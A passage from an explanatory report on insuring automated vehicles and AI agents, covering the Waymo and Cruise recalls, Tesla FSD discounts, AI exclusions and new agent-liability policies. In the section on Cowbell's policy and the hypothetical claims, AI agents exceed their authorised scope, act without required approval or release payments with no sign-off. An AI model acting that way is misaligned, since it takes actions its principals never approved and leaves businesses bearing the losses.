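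The investigation found a specific fault that engineers could correct, and it exposed a misleading report. A claims record would have shown only one very expensive claim. But an insurer cannot work out from this case how often Cruise's software misread a collision, because nobody published how often its cars correctly stayed still after comparable collisions.

### Waymo's recalls and California's freeway order

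Recalling an automated vehicle seldom requires a trip to a garage. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update the software itself. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. Every affected car had received the new software by the time Waymo filed the report. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. These filings are useful descriptions of what went wrong, but the number of recalls is a poor measure of safety because a company that looks hard for faults and reports them promptly will file more.

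A third recall concerned freeway construction zones. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026), Waymo cars in California and Arizona had driven past ramp closure signs in more than a dozen incidents since early April. The problem then outlasted several attempts to fix it:

- **19 April 2026:** Five more cars failed to respond correctly to closures, and Waymo cut back its freeway driving while engineers worked on the problem, as Quartz (2026) reported.
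- **18 May:** Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area went around traffic cones and drove through lanes where crews were working.
- **8 June:** Waymo's safety board authorised a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles.
- **16 June:** Waymo began updating the software to recognise and avoid closed zones, according to the recall record *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).
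- **11 November:** The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways.

The California DMV ordered Waymo to halt freeway rides in the state after three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. It called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to the public and will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem (Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026)). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the second halt to Waymo's California freeway service that year.

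Waymo gave two possible causes in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026): the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Without a similarly detailed account of the November incidents, outsiders cannot tell whether the June update failed or the cars had met a different problem. Either way, an insurer could not have assumed in June that the recall had removed the risk.

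Waymo told Ars Technica, in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026), that the recent encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. A liability insurer's claims record would therefore not have included them. The 82% reduction in injury crashes could not have revealed the problem either, because that comparison covers only surface streets. Yet a car driving at speed among road workers could kill several people, and the DMV considered the risk serious enough to stop the service.

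An insurer could not calculate a loss rate from these incidents alone. It would also need to know how many closures Waymo's cars passed correctly, how often human drivers enter closed lanes, and how many such entries end in a crash. The DMV did not need those figures to decide that the cars should stay off freeways until Waymo had fixed the fault.

### Britain's plan for two kinds of investigation

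In the Cruise case, NHTSA was trying to learn why the car had moved, and it could also penalise the company for what it reported. Britain intends to separate these functions. The Department for Transport plans a regulator that will look into traffic infractions and other incidents and decide whether to impose sanctions. Separate statutory inspectors will investigate why incidents happened, without assigning blame or liability, and publish non-binding recommendations.

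Under the 2024 Act, inspectors can investigate more than crashes. They may investigate an incident on a British road if an authorised automated vehicle was there and the incident caused, or could have caused, damage to a person or property. The vehicle doesn't have to appear to be at fault. The department's examples include near misses, a misread sensor and a passenger's whiplash after an emergency stop. Incursions like those on Route 101 would qualify, even if no one made a claim.

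Since the government cannot yet authorise any vehicles, a crash in the pilot scheme would for now fall outside the inspectors' remit.

Inspectors will be able to enter premises and compel people to hand over evidence, though the department expects them to seek cooperation first. A "data-sharing firewall" will prevent the regulator from obtaining evidence from inspectors. Inspectors can still use data the regulator holds, and the department wants them to do so where this avoids asking a company twice. The firewall does not cover inspectors' conclusions, so if they found that a model of car could not recognise road closures, they could publish that finding, and the regulator could open its own inquiry.

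The model comes from aviation, where Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation makes prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation. Britain's existing investigators of air, sea and rail accidents work on similar principles. The reasoning is that pilots and engineers will admit mistakes more readily if the investigator cannot punish them. This is especially important for near misses, which may leave no wreckage or injured person, so investigators may depend on someone choosing to report them.

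The Cruise case supports part of that argument. Employees who saw regulators as opponents volunteered too little information, and some might have spoken more freely to inspectors with no power over the company's permits. But the federal penalties were for an incomplete and false report, not for the collision. A promise not to assign blame would not have guaranteed an honest report, and Britain will still need a regulator that can punish companies for misleading it. The 2024 Act makes it an offence to give regulators false or misleading information about safety.

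No-blame investigations pose a different problem for insurers, because the inspectors may hold the best evidence for a recovery claim against the manufacturer. Without that evidence, the insurer must reconstruct the crash from data it has no general right to see. But if inspectors share their evidence freely, manufacturers will treat every interview as preparation for a lawsuit. The disclosure duty that ministers are considering would ease this conflict by letting insurers build their case without the inspectors' interviews.

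English and American law differ on how far courts can use accident investigators' work. In 2014 the Court of Appeal allowed a bereaved family to rely on an Air Accidents Investigation Branch report in a negligence claim against a pilot. American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's reports from damages claims, although litigants can use its investigators' factual findings. The American rule seems better suited to automated vehicles, because it lets an insurer use the facts of a crash without letting the inspectors' opinion on its cause decide who is liable. The Department for Transport has left open when British courts may admit the inspectors' evidence, and manufacturers will probably want to know before they decide how frank to be with inspectors.

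## Whether premiums have made automated vehicles safer

Supporters of compulsory insurance expect higher premiums for unsafe fleets to push companies towards safer designs. Research on ordinary motoring shows that some drivers take more care when their premium depends on it. For automated driving, the public evidence so far shows only that a few insurers charge less. These lower prices may reward safety that engineers had already achieved for other reasons, so they do not show that premiums made the vehicles safer.

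### How a premium could change a design

The mechanism has three steps:

1. The insurer observes that one fleet or design is riskier than another. It needs loss data, or an inspection whose results it trusts.
2. It charges more for the riskier one. Customers must not be able to escape the charge by moving to an insurer with a flat price, and American insurers also need state regulators to accept their rates.
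3. The policyholder finds it cheaper to reduce the risk than to pay. This works only if the policyholder controls whatever causes the losses.

Suppose a software change would prevent a third of the invented fleet's 15 claims a year, which cost $90,000 in total. The change would save $30,000 a year and cost $20,000 a year to run, so it is worth making, but how much the operator itself saves depends on how it pays for its losses.

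| Arrangement | Operator's yearly saving | Covers the $20,000 cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Same premium for every fleet | $0 | No |
| Premium adjusted after one year of claims | about $4,100 | No |
| Insurer inspects the change and prices it fully | about $42,900 | Yes |
| No insurance, operator pays all claims | $30,000 | Yes |

In the second row, the improved fleet has 10 claims in its first year, which have a credibility of only 0.10, so the insurer passes on about a tenth of the improvement. More years of claims would raise the discount, but by then the developer may have replaced the software. In the third row, the insurer cuts the premium without waiting for claims. The saving exceeds $30,000 because the insurer's expenses are a fixed share of the premium. To price this way, the insurer needs engineers who can judge the change and a developer willing to show it to them.

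### Operators that carry their own risk

The self-insured operator in the last row of the table complicates the usual argument for insurance. It produces no premium for outsiders to read, but it has a stronger incentive to prevent crashes than an operator whose premium barely reflects its record. That incentive is limited to losses the company has the assets to pay. A start-up with $20 million in the bank has little more financial reason to prevent a crash that costs $200 million than one that costs $50 million.

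A high deductible (the part of each claim that the policyholder pays first) has a similar effect. With a deductible of $100,000, the invented fleet would pay nearly all its ordinary claims itself. Its premium would reflect only rare, very large claims, for which the insurer has the least data.

Some companies own a captive, an insurer set up to cover its parent. A premium paid to a captive stays within the group, although the captive may buy reinsurance, which gives part of the risk an outside price. Claims Journal's *Lyft and Uber Fly to Hawaii to Build Their Own Captive Insurers* (2019) traced one captive to Lyft and another to Uber executives. Both firms were then managing the risks of millions of human drivers, but the arrangement would suit a driverless fleet equally well.

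Stanley, Grisé and Anderson (2020) drew on 43 experts from 35 organisations for *Autonomous Vehicles and the Future of Auto Insurance*, a RAND study that insurers partly funded. They concluded that fleet operators might self-insure and would be large enough to pursue manufacturers for the cost of defects. One expert thought operators might have to keep more of the risk than they expected, because insurers had no data. If so, premiums would be the weakest signal of risk while the technology was new, when outsiders would most want one.

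### What is public about Waymo's insurance

Waymo buys at least some cover from outside insurers, but how much of its risk it keeps is not public. Miller (2018), in *Waymo’s Driverless Application Is Scrubbed of Insurance Details*, reported that when Waymo applied to test 39 minivans without drivers in California, the state's motor vehicle department withheld the names of Waymo's insurers and the policy limits. The public could still see that Waymo had general and motor liability policies. According to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which wanted the withheld details released, Waymo had called them "trade secrets".

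Later information is just as limited. Tilia Gode of Waymo compared its cover to a taxi company's fleet policy (Fortune, 2025). Waymo also buys medical cover for its riders from an outside insurer, with no deductible. A Waymo job advertisement, *Insurance Risk Manager*, mentions "large, complex insurance renewals", which suggests that the company regularly seeks cover on the insurance market. According to Risk & Insurance's *2026 Risk All Stars* (2026), Waymo's parent, Alphabet, had to fit this cover into a group-wide balance between the risks it keeps and those it passes on.

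Europe may produce more evidence. In September 2026 Waymo and Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, announced that they would work together on motor fleet and liability insurance, claims handling and safety research, starting in Germany. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reports that Allianz's technical centre will contribute crash analysis and that the companies may publish joint research once they have operating data. An insurer with its own crash engineers could plausibly persuade a developer to change a design. Waymo doesn't plan to start its commercial service in Munich until the end of 2027, so the partnership has no record to judge yet.

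The known design changes at Cruise and Waymo came through safety recalls. Insurers may have asked for changes privately, but fleet insurance contracts are confidential, and neither side has much reason to publish such requests. To show that a premium led to a design change, researchers would need to see the insurer's demand or quotation and evidence that the developer acted on it.

### A fleet whose premium fell

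The Chinese driverless-taxi company Pony.ai has disclosed how its premiums changed, but not their amounts. In its *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), chief executive James Peng told investors that vehicle insurance costs had fallen 18% since the previous renewal. The premium had already been about half that of a typical taxi with a human driver. If taxi premiums had not changed, the new premium would be about 41% of a typical taxi's.

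Peng attributed the fall to insurers' growing recognition of the company's safety record. That explanation is reasonable, and would mean the first two steps of the mechanism were working. But he gave no claim counts, mileage, policy limits or deductibles, and a company can also cut its premium by accepting a higher deductible or getting a better price for a larger fleet. Pony.ai also needed a good safety record to run driverless taxis at all, so we can't tell whether it would have built a less safe system if insurance had been cheaper.

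### Lemonade's discount for Tesla drivers

The clearest published price for automated driving is for a system that a human has to supervise. In January 2026, Lemonade began charging about 50% less per mile while a Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system is engaged. Lemonade calls the product "Autonomous Car" insurance, but a Tesla using FSD is not an automated vehicle, and the claims come from the software and driver together.

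With the customer's permission, Lemonade connects to the car through Tesla's data service and counts FSD and manual miles separately. Customers therefore can't misstate their mileage, but the method depends on Tesla's cooperation.

Lemonade justifies the price with figures from Tesla, which reports that FSD reduces crashes by 52% overall, by 63% away from highways and by 14% on highways. InsideEVs noted that some experts question how reliable Tesla's data is. Even if the figures are right, a flat discount misprices some drivers. If an owner uses FSD only on highways, his expected claims fall by 14%, assuming the average claim costs the same, but his price for those miles falls by half. If Lemonade's rate for manual driving exactly covers its costs, the discounted rate would cover only 58% of the cost of those highway miles.

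A comparison of crash rates can also mislead because drivers choose when to switch the system on. If they take over in heavy rain or at confusing junctions, FSD's miles will be easier than theirs. Lemonade would learn more by comparing claims from similar roads and weather, and by deciding in advance how to count a crash in which the driver grabbed the wheel a second before impact.

Tesla's own insurance business offers an FSD discount of up to 10%, according to Electrek. That discount may work differently from Lemonade's. If it applies to the whole premium, a customer who used FSD for a fifth of her miles would save about the same 10% with Lemonade. Tesla's lower figure therefore may not mean that the company with the most data has the least confidence in the system.

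The saving gives some owners a reason to use FSD more, but only a weak reason to subscribe. Electric car owners pay an average of $3,159 a year for insurance, according to EMARKETER's *Lemonade’s Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance*. FSD costs $99 a month, or $1,188 a year. Even if the whole premium varied with mileage, an owner would have to use FSD for about 75% of her miles before the discount covered the subscription.

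She also can't change the software. Her premium can influence Tesla's engineers only if lower insurance bills help Tesla sell cars and subscriptions. Lemonade has tried to strengthen that link by promising to cut its prices further as FSD becomes safer. If Lemonade set a separate rate for each software version, Tesla would have a commercial reason to improve the next one, and outsiders would have a public estimate of how much the risk had changed.

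Lemonade later extended the discount to Oregon, Indiana and Colorado, and in October it added Teslas with older hardware (Lemonade, 2026). The expansion shows the company wants more of these customers, but an insurer can expand an unprofitable product to gain market share. To judge the 50% figure, outsiders would need the number and cost of claims on FSD miles and on manual miles, preferably for the same drivers.

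Other insurers are more cautious. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association of American mutual insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers rate automated miles differently. Repair costs could have a large effect on premiums. If a system halves the number of claims but its sensors raise the average claim by 40%, the pure premium falls by only 30%.

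An earlier discount also came too soon. In 2017 the insurer Root offered a discount to drivers who used Autopilot, Tesla's earlier system, after a federal investigation into a fatal crash (Fortune (2017)). The investigators had reported that crash rates fell by about 40% after Tesla added automatic steering. Two years later, the statistician Randy Whitfield obtained the data and found that only about an eighth of the cars had complete mileage records, and that the crash rate among those cars had gone up.

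### How ordinary drivers respond

Economists have much better evidence on human drivers, because insurers have changed prices for large numbers of them. Some of the best comes from telematics, in which an insurer records how a person drives and uses the record to set the premium. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a large American insurer that offered customers a possible discount for accepting temporary monitoring (*Buying Data from Consumers*, 2021). They compared claims by the same drivers during and after monitoring, and used unmonitored drivers to allow for general trends. Drivers were about 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them.

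That is a large effect, but it applies to people who volunteered, and it depended on the monitoring. In *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019) similarly found that drivers on a telematics policy braked hard about 21% less often after six months, though they did not drive fewer miles. Hard braking is only a proxy for crashes, so this is weaker evidence about safety than Jin and Vasserman's claims data.

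Experience rating has a more mixed record. Quebec's public insurer began charging drivers according to their penalty points in 1992, and *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues, 2011) estimated that traffic violations fell by 15%. French insurers raise a driver's premium by 25% after a fully at-fault claim, which makes another claim more expensive. If drivers respond by driving more carefully, claims should become less likely after the first one. *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data* (Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet, 2003) looked for this pattern and did not find it.

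The difference may be that a telematics customer who brakes too hard finds out within days and can correct it on the next trip, while a claim comes once in several years and may feel like bad luck. A fleet operator is like the telematics customer because it has detailed records of every journey and controls how its vehicles drive. An insurer with access to those records might influence the operator more than one that waits for claims. But this assumes that companies respond as individual motorists do, and a company that already monitors its near misses may have little to learn from its insurer.

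### Crash tests that insurers pay for

American insurers have also influenced vehicle design without using premiums, through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crashes new cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. The first 11 cars tested were all from luxury or near-luxury brands, and only three earned one of the top two grades. Manufacturers then strengthened their cars, and good ratings became common.

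Some manufacturers strengthened only the side that IIHS tested. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating. IIHS then added a passenger-side rating, which gave manufacturers a reason to strengthen that side too.

The ratings track deaths in real crashes. In a 2011 study, IIHS found that drivers of cars with good side-impact ratings were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars with poor ratings, after adjusting for factors such as the driver's age and the vehicle's weight. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement manufacturers would have made anyway, but the sudden redesigns after a new test are hard to explain without the ratings.

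In 2024, IIHS applied the same method to driver assistance, rating how well 14 systems keep drivers attentive and prevent misuse. Eleven got the lowest grade, including Tesla's Autopilot and an earlier version of FSD. The ratings cover safeguards, not crash rates, so Lemonade's discount could still be correct. But drivers would not learn about these weak safeguards from the discount alone.

### Do insurers regulate well?

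Legal scholars disagree about how much insurers improve safety. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can often do a government regulator's work, and sometimes do it better. Insurers collect data on losses, lose money when they misjudge a risk, and compete for customers. They can also set conditions, inspect premises, advise on precautions and refuse cover.

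Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers seldom use these powers to much effect. If an insurer pays for safety research, its competitors may benefit from the results. Customers can leave for a company that asks fewer questions. An insurer can also make money from unsafe customers, as long as it predicts their losses and charges enough.

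The evidence from telematics supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument, because insurers could measure behaviour cheaply, customers could change it, and claims fell. The IIHS also supports their argument, because it is funded by insurers and changed how companies build cars. But it did so by publishing its results and embarrassing manufacturers, and insurers had to share the cost because no single insurer would have captured the benefit. Abraham and Schwarcz's account explains that arrangement well.

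The evidence from automated vehicles so far favors Abraham and Schwarcz's argument. Pony.ai and Lemonade show that insurers will lower premiums when they believe the risk is lower, but Lemonade relied on the manufacturer's estimate of that risk. NAMIC's members still lack data they want. A jointly funded testing body may be the more promising model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for AI agents, citing IIHS. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from a larger market, though the IIHS record supports the idea.

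### The effect of making insurance compulsory

To measure how compulsory insurance affects the safety of automated vehicles, researchers would need to compare similar vehicles under different insurance rules. They cannot do this in Britain while no vehicle is on the official list. American states do have different rules. Arizona requires no more insurance for a driverless car than for an ordinary one, while California requires $5 million of cover, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). But Waymo develops its software for both states, so a stricter rule in one would affect its cars in the other. California's rule is also a condition of its permits, so researchers could not easily separate the effect of the insurance from that of the permit. The studies of Waymo's claims and crashes cannot isolate the effect of insurance either, because they compare its cars with human drivers.

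Regulators' influence through permits and recalls is easier to see than insurers' influence through premiums. Cruise's suspension and recall had dates, stated reasons and a known change to the software, whereas a premium may change once a year for reasons known only to the insurer and the operator. Some of the insurers' influence may therefore be hidden. Still, a suspension stops the whole service at once, and few operators would lose as much from a higher premium.

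For ordinary cars, researchers have been able to compare states before and after they made insurance compulsory. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from 1970 to 1998 and found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured. They attribute this to moral hazard, meaning that insured drivers take less care. A passenger in a driverless taxi isn't driving, so moral hazard would have to affect the company that designs or runs the car. For example, a developer that bought full cover at a flat price might then spend less on preventing crashes.

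## What the market for AI agent insurance has recorded so far

Unlike motor insurers, who know which of their policies cover a car, many insurers do not know which of their policies cover an AI agent. The broker Aon, cited by Trout and colleagues, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in older policies that do not mention AI. A few companies now sell policies written for AI agents, but they have published much more about what those policies cover than about the claims they have paid.

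### Silent cover

Insurers call cover silent when a policy neither names a risk nor excludes it, so the insurer may owe for a risk it hasn't priced. An errors and omissions (E&O) policy pays when a firm's professional mistakes cost a client money. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, for example, Daniel Woods of the cyber insurer Coalition suggested that a business might be able to claim on such a policy for a chatbot's wrong answers, although the underwriter probably had human mistakes in mind.

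An agent's mistake can also fall outside every policy a company holds. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) points out that general liability policies often exclude software services, that errors and omissions (E&O) policies may cover defective software but not injuries, and that cyber policies usually cover data breaches but not an agent's decisions. For example, a cyber policy limited to breaches might not have paid to restore PocketOS's deleted data, because nobody had broken in.

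Silent cover also makes losses hard to count. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide from the insurer Chubb, explains that most AI risks do not create a new type of claim. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to steal a payroll, the insurer records a crime loss. An insurer may already have paid for dozens of mistakes by AI agents and have no way to identify those claims in its files.

Trout and colleagues warn that underwriters may be too relaxed about AI risk. Nearly half of respondents in a survey of the Lloyd's insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The comparison is weak evidence because the two surveys covered different companies and asked different questions.

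### The spread of exclusions

Insurers have started to remove AI from older policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional forms that took effect in January 2026. They let insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures other people or damages their property. The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, which covers both a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that moves money without distinguishing their risks.

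Other insurers wrote their own exclusions. W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for directors' liability, errors-and-omissions and fiduciary policies, removes cover for claims over any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". On a literal reading, an accountant could lose cover for negligent advice because she used AI to draft it. Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions. American regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms by the spring of 2026, according to Trout and colleagues.

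That percentage counts forms rather than policies, and an insurer can win approval for an exclusion but seldom use it, so the figure doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. The businesses may not know either. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warned brokers that most of their clients had not checked their cover. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) found exclusions and lower limits for AI appearing in cyber, professional indemnity and directors' policies too. The law firm Fenwick has seen insurers exclude AI more often than they explicitly cover it.

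Exclusions settle arguments about what a policy covers, but an insurer that excludes agents because it has no claims history will not build that history. Eric Lowenstein, who runs an Australian underwriting agency, expects exclusion to be temporary. In Insurance Business' *AI is the next cyber*, he described a pattern in which insurers cover a new exposure by default, then exclude it, and finally sell dedicated cover with its own price and limits. The market has moved some way towards dedicated cover. DLA Piper (2024) published a broker's view that only one dedicated AI product existed, and buyers can now choose from several.

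### How much cover a business can buy

Insurers sell explicit AI cover either as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate policy. Daniel Winn, a London broker, said in Insurance Business' *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* that some insurers add AI cover up to the policy's full limit, while one or two cap it at around £250,000. He attributed the caution to a lack of claims data. Cowbell (2026), an American insurer, introduced a cyber policy in April with explicit AI cover and limits of up to $10 million, for companies with revenues between $250 million and $1 billion.

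Trout and colleagues describe standalone policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow, with limits of up to $50 million. They estimate that the largest companies will want 10 to 100 times as much cover. A limit shows how much an insurer is willing to lose on one customer, which depends partly on how little it thinks it knows about the risk. Two insurers could therefore offer limits of £250,000 and £5 million for the same agent and still agree on how often it will fail.

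### Cowbell's policy for small businesses

In November 2026 Cowbell announced a standalone policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. Sales begin on 1 January 2027, so it has no claims yet. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the policy pays after an "AI Incident". This includes an AI tool that:

- exceeds its authorised scope or acts without a required approval
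- exposes data without authorisation
- produces inaccurate or unsafe output
- fails to stay within established controls

Manipulation by an attacker, a gradual decline in the model's performance and algorithmic discrimination can also count. The policy covers claims against the business as well as the business's own losses, which may include the cost of investigating the incident and correcting bad output, unrecoverable money that an agent paid out, and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. Liability cover may extend to claims for discrimination, copyright infringement, injury and property damage.

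Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes three hypothetical claims. In one, an accounts payable agent misreads approval statuses and releases duplicate payments with no human sign-off. If it sent out $400,000 by mistake and suppliers returned $310,000, but one supplier went into liquidation still holding the other $90,000, the business would have a direct loss of $90,000. (The amounts are invented.)

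Several of the triggers depend on rules that the policyholder writes. If one firm requires approval for payments above $1,000 and another lets its agent pay any amount, a mistaken $5,000 payment breaks an approval rule only at the first firm. The second firm might still claim for inaccurate output, but the stricter firm would look worse to an insurer that compared firms by counting unapproved actions.

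Cowbell's underwriters assess how well a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have, and what controls govern them. Businesses that use Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT can get these assessments through software connectors. The assessments collect information close to what Zhu wanted underwriters to collect, but Cowbell has not shown that they predict losses.

The launch announcement gave no limits, exclusions or price. Outsiders may never see the price, because Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally frees an insurer from filing its rates and wording with state regulators for approval. Insurers do submit exclusions from ordinary policies to those regulators. The public record therefore shows more about where insurers refuse to cover agents than about what they charge to cover them.

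### Harbor's monitoring and insurance

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, combines insurance with software that monitors AI agents. It announced $10 million of initial funding in October. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), the company lists every agent a customer runs and measures the risk of each one. It checks each decision, blocks those that break the customer's rules, and reassesses an agent's risk whenever its model, tools or data change. Harbor then insures the remaining risk.

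This is the company's description of its own product. The announcement gave no trigger more specific than an agent failing or causing a loss, and it gave no limits, exclusions or price. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor as covering the remaining risk with its own money. A company with $10 million could not pay many large claims, so customers would need to know whether a bigger insurer backs the policy.

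Harbor's method could still produce unusually good data. Suppose a customer's agents make 2 million decisions in a year, Harbor blocks 3,000 of them, and 4 of the decisions it allows cause a loss. Harbor would then have counts of exposure, near misses and losses for the same agents, before and after each update. Waymo's claims studies covered only exposure and losses. But Harbor would have to publish the figures, and customers' rules would have to be similar enough to compare.

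### AIUC and its standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, has written a standard for agents called AIUC-1. To be certified, a company must have the controls the standard requires and reach set scores in standardised tests, which evaluators repeat every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter.

Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards on how they handle hallucinations, where a model states something false as fact. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check an answer against its sources, and makes the certificate depend on passing outside tests. NIST, the American standards agency, only recommends safeguards. STAR for AI, a security standard, covers hallucinations only under a general check on outputs. ISO 42001, an international management standard, does not mention them. But AIUC-1 takes more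 effort to follow, changes often, and leaves out the cloud and model providers on which an agent depends.

AIUC employees disclose that they helped write this comparison, and their co-authors take no position on whether AIUC-1 is better than the others. A more useful test would compare insurance claims from certified and uncertified agents doing similar work. IIHS showed that its crash ratings correlated with deaths on the road, but AIUC does not appear to have published anything comparable.

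A certificate is also separate from an insurance policy. It shows that an agent met the requirements when evaluators tested it, while the policy sets what the insurer pays. Trout and colleagues describe standalone policies in general as covering failures such as hallucinations, data leaks, copyright infringement and damage to reputation.

They also advise insurers to exclude losses that originate with the model provider, because one fault there could affect many customers at once. This exclusion would be difficult to apply. If an agent quotes the wrong price, the insurer would pay if the business had given the agent an old price list, but not if the model invented the price. Without detailed logs, a claims adjuster may be unable to tell which happened.

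### Performance guarantees

The reinsurer Munich Re sells a narrower product, aiSure, which insures promises about how well an AI system will perform. If a vendor promises that its software will misread no more than 2% of invoices and it misreads 5%, the vendor owes its customer compensation, which Munich Re covers.

A guarantee like this specifies a task, a unit that an outsider can count, and an error rate to compare with the result, which is much of what an insurer needs for a measurement. Such guarantees work best for repetitive tasks with right and wrong answers, but an agent that plans its own work may never do the same job twice. Trout and colleagues expect guarantees to make up a shrinking share of AI cover.

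None of these sellers appears to publish its premiums. The closest public evidence is a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for dedicated cover of generative AI. The survey gives some indication of demand but doesn't measure the cost of claims.

### The losses on record

As far as Trout and colleagues know, public databases of AI incidents rarely if ever give the cost in dollars, so an underwriter can use them to imagine what might go wrong but not to calculate how severe the losses would be. John Farley of the broker Gallagher said "we also know that the claims are out there", but gave no number. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal incident database because pricing needs data on loss frequency and severity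 that nobody has collected.

Court cases provide a few loss amounts. For example, SafeRent Solutions settled a housing discrimination case over its tenant-screening algorithm for $2.3 million, though the algorithm scored applicants and did not act as an agent. Most cases settle privately, often years after the event. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024, but these are allegations, and the increase partly reflects growth in the number of people using AI.

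Agents' failures can also go unnoticed. A car crash is obvious, but an agent may keep running normally while it produces plausible errors. In another of Cowbell's hypothetical claims, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns using outdated rates. Nobody would know until the tax authority wrote to the clients, and by then the agent might have filed hundreds of returns.

### An index of incidents and usage

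AIUC wanted a measure like road deaths per mile to find out whether AI systems are failing less often relative to how much people use them. No data set counts both incidents and usage consistently, so the company built an index for each and compared how fast they grew between 2023 and 2025.

The incident index averages four series, each measured relative to its own first year:

| Series | What it counts | Main weakness |
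|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Publicly reported incidents | Depends on press coverage |
| OpenAI's disclosures | Notices received, moderation decisions and child-safety reports | Rises when the company looks harder |
| Anthropic's disclosures | Banned accounts and child-safety reports | Same, and much of the 2023 data is missing |
| Lawsuits | 173 cases filed from 2023 to 2025 | Allegations, mostly American |

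The usage index averages Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models processed, and what businesses spent on access to models. AIUC gave business spending double weight because the other measures mainly reflect consumer use.

From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its initial level, or roughly 100% a year, and the usage index rose to 19.26 times, or roughly 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%, to 0.196 times their 2023 level.

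AIUC then recalculated the ratio after removing one or two series at a time. With any one series removed, the ratio still fell by 69% to 89%. With two removed, it fell in 44 of the 45 combinations and rose sharply in the one that excluded both the incident database and the lawsuits. AIUC attributes that rise partly to missing 2023 data. The result therefore does not depend on any single series, but a bias shared by several series could still affect it.

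Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend. They also note that the incident index mixes real harm with attempted misuse that a company stopped, and that businesses have reasons to keep their failures quiet. They suspect that public reports are missing a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the ratio fall even if the systems were no safer.

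The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement than the combined index, which implies a fall of more than 50% a year. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. Better detection may have inflated OpenAI's count, and one year is a short period, but an underwriter would have no good reason to prefer the index's larger figure.

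Neither index measures agents separately. Most of the incidents involve consumers, and a banned chatbot account is weak evidence about the risk that an agent will pay the wrong supplier. The usage index also averages people, messages, tokens and dollars, so an insurer could not use it as a unit of exposure and charge a set rate per point.

Even if the frequency of incidents per unit of usage really fell by 80%, agents might not become cheaper to insure. Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing, and contrast a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with the wrongful death suits of 2025. If the average loss became five times as expensive, the pure premium per unit of usage would not change. The insurer would also face nearly four times as many incidents in total because of the growth in usage, so Trout and colleagues want premiums to depend on a customer's AI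 usage as well as its revenue.

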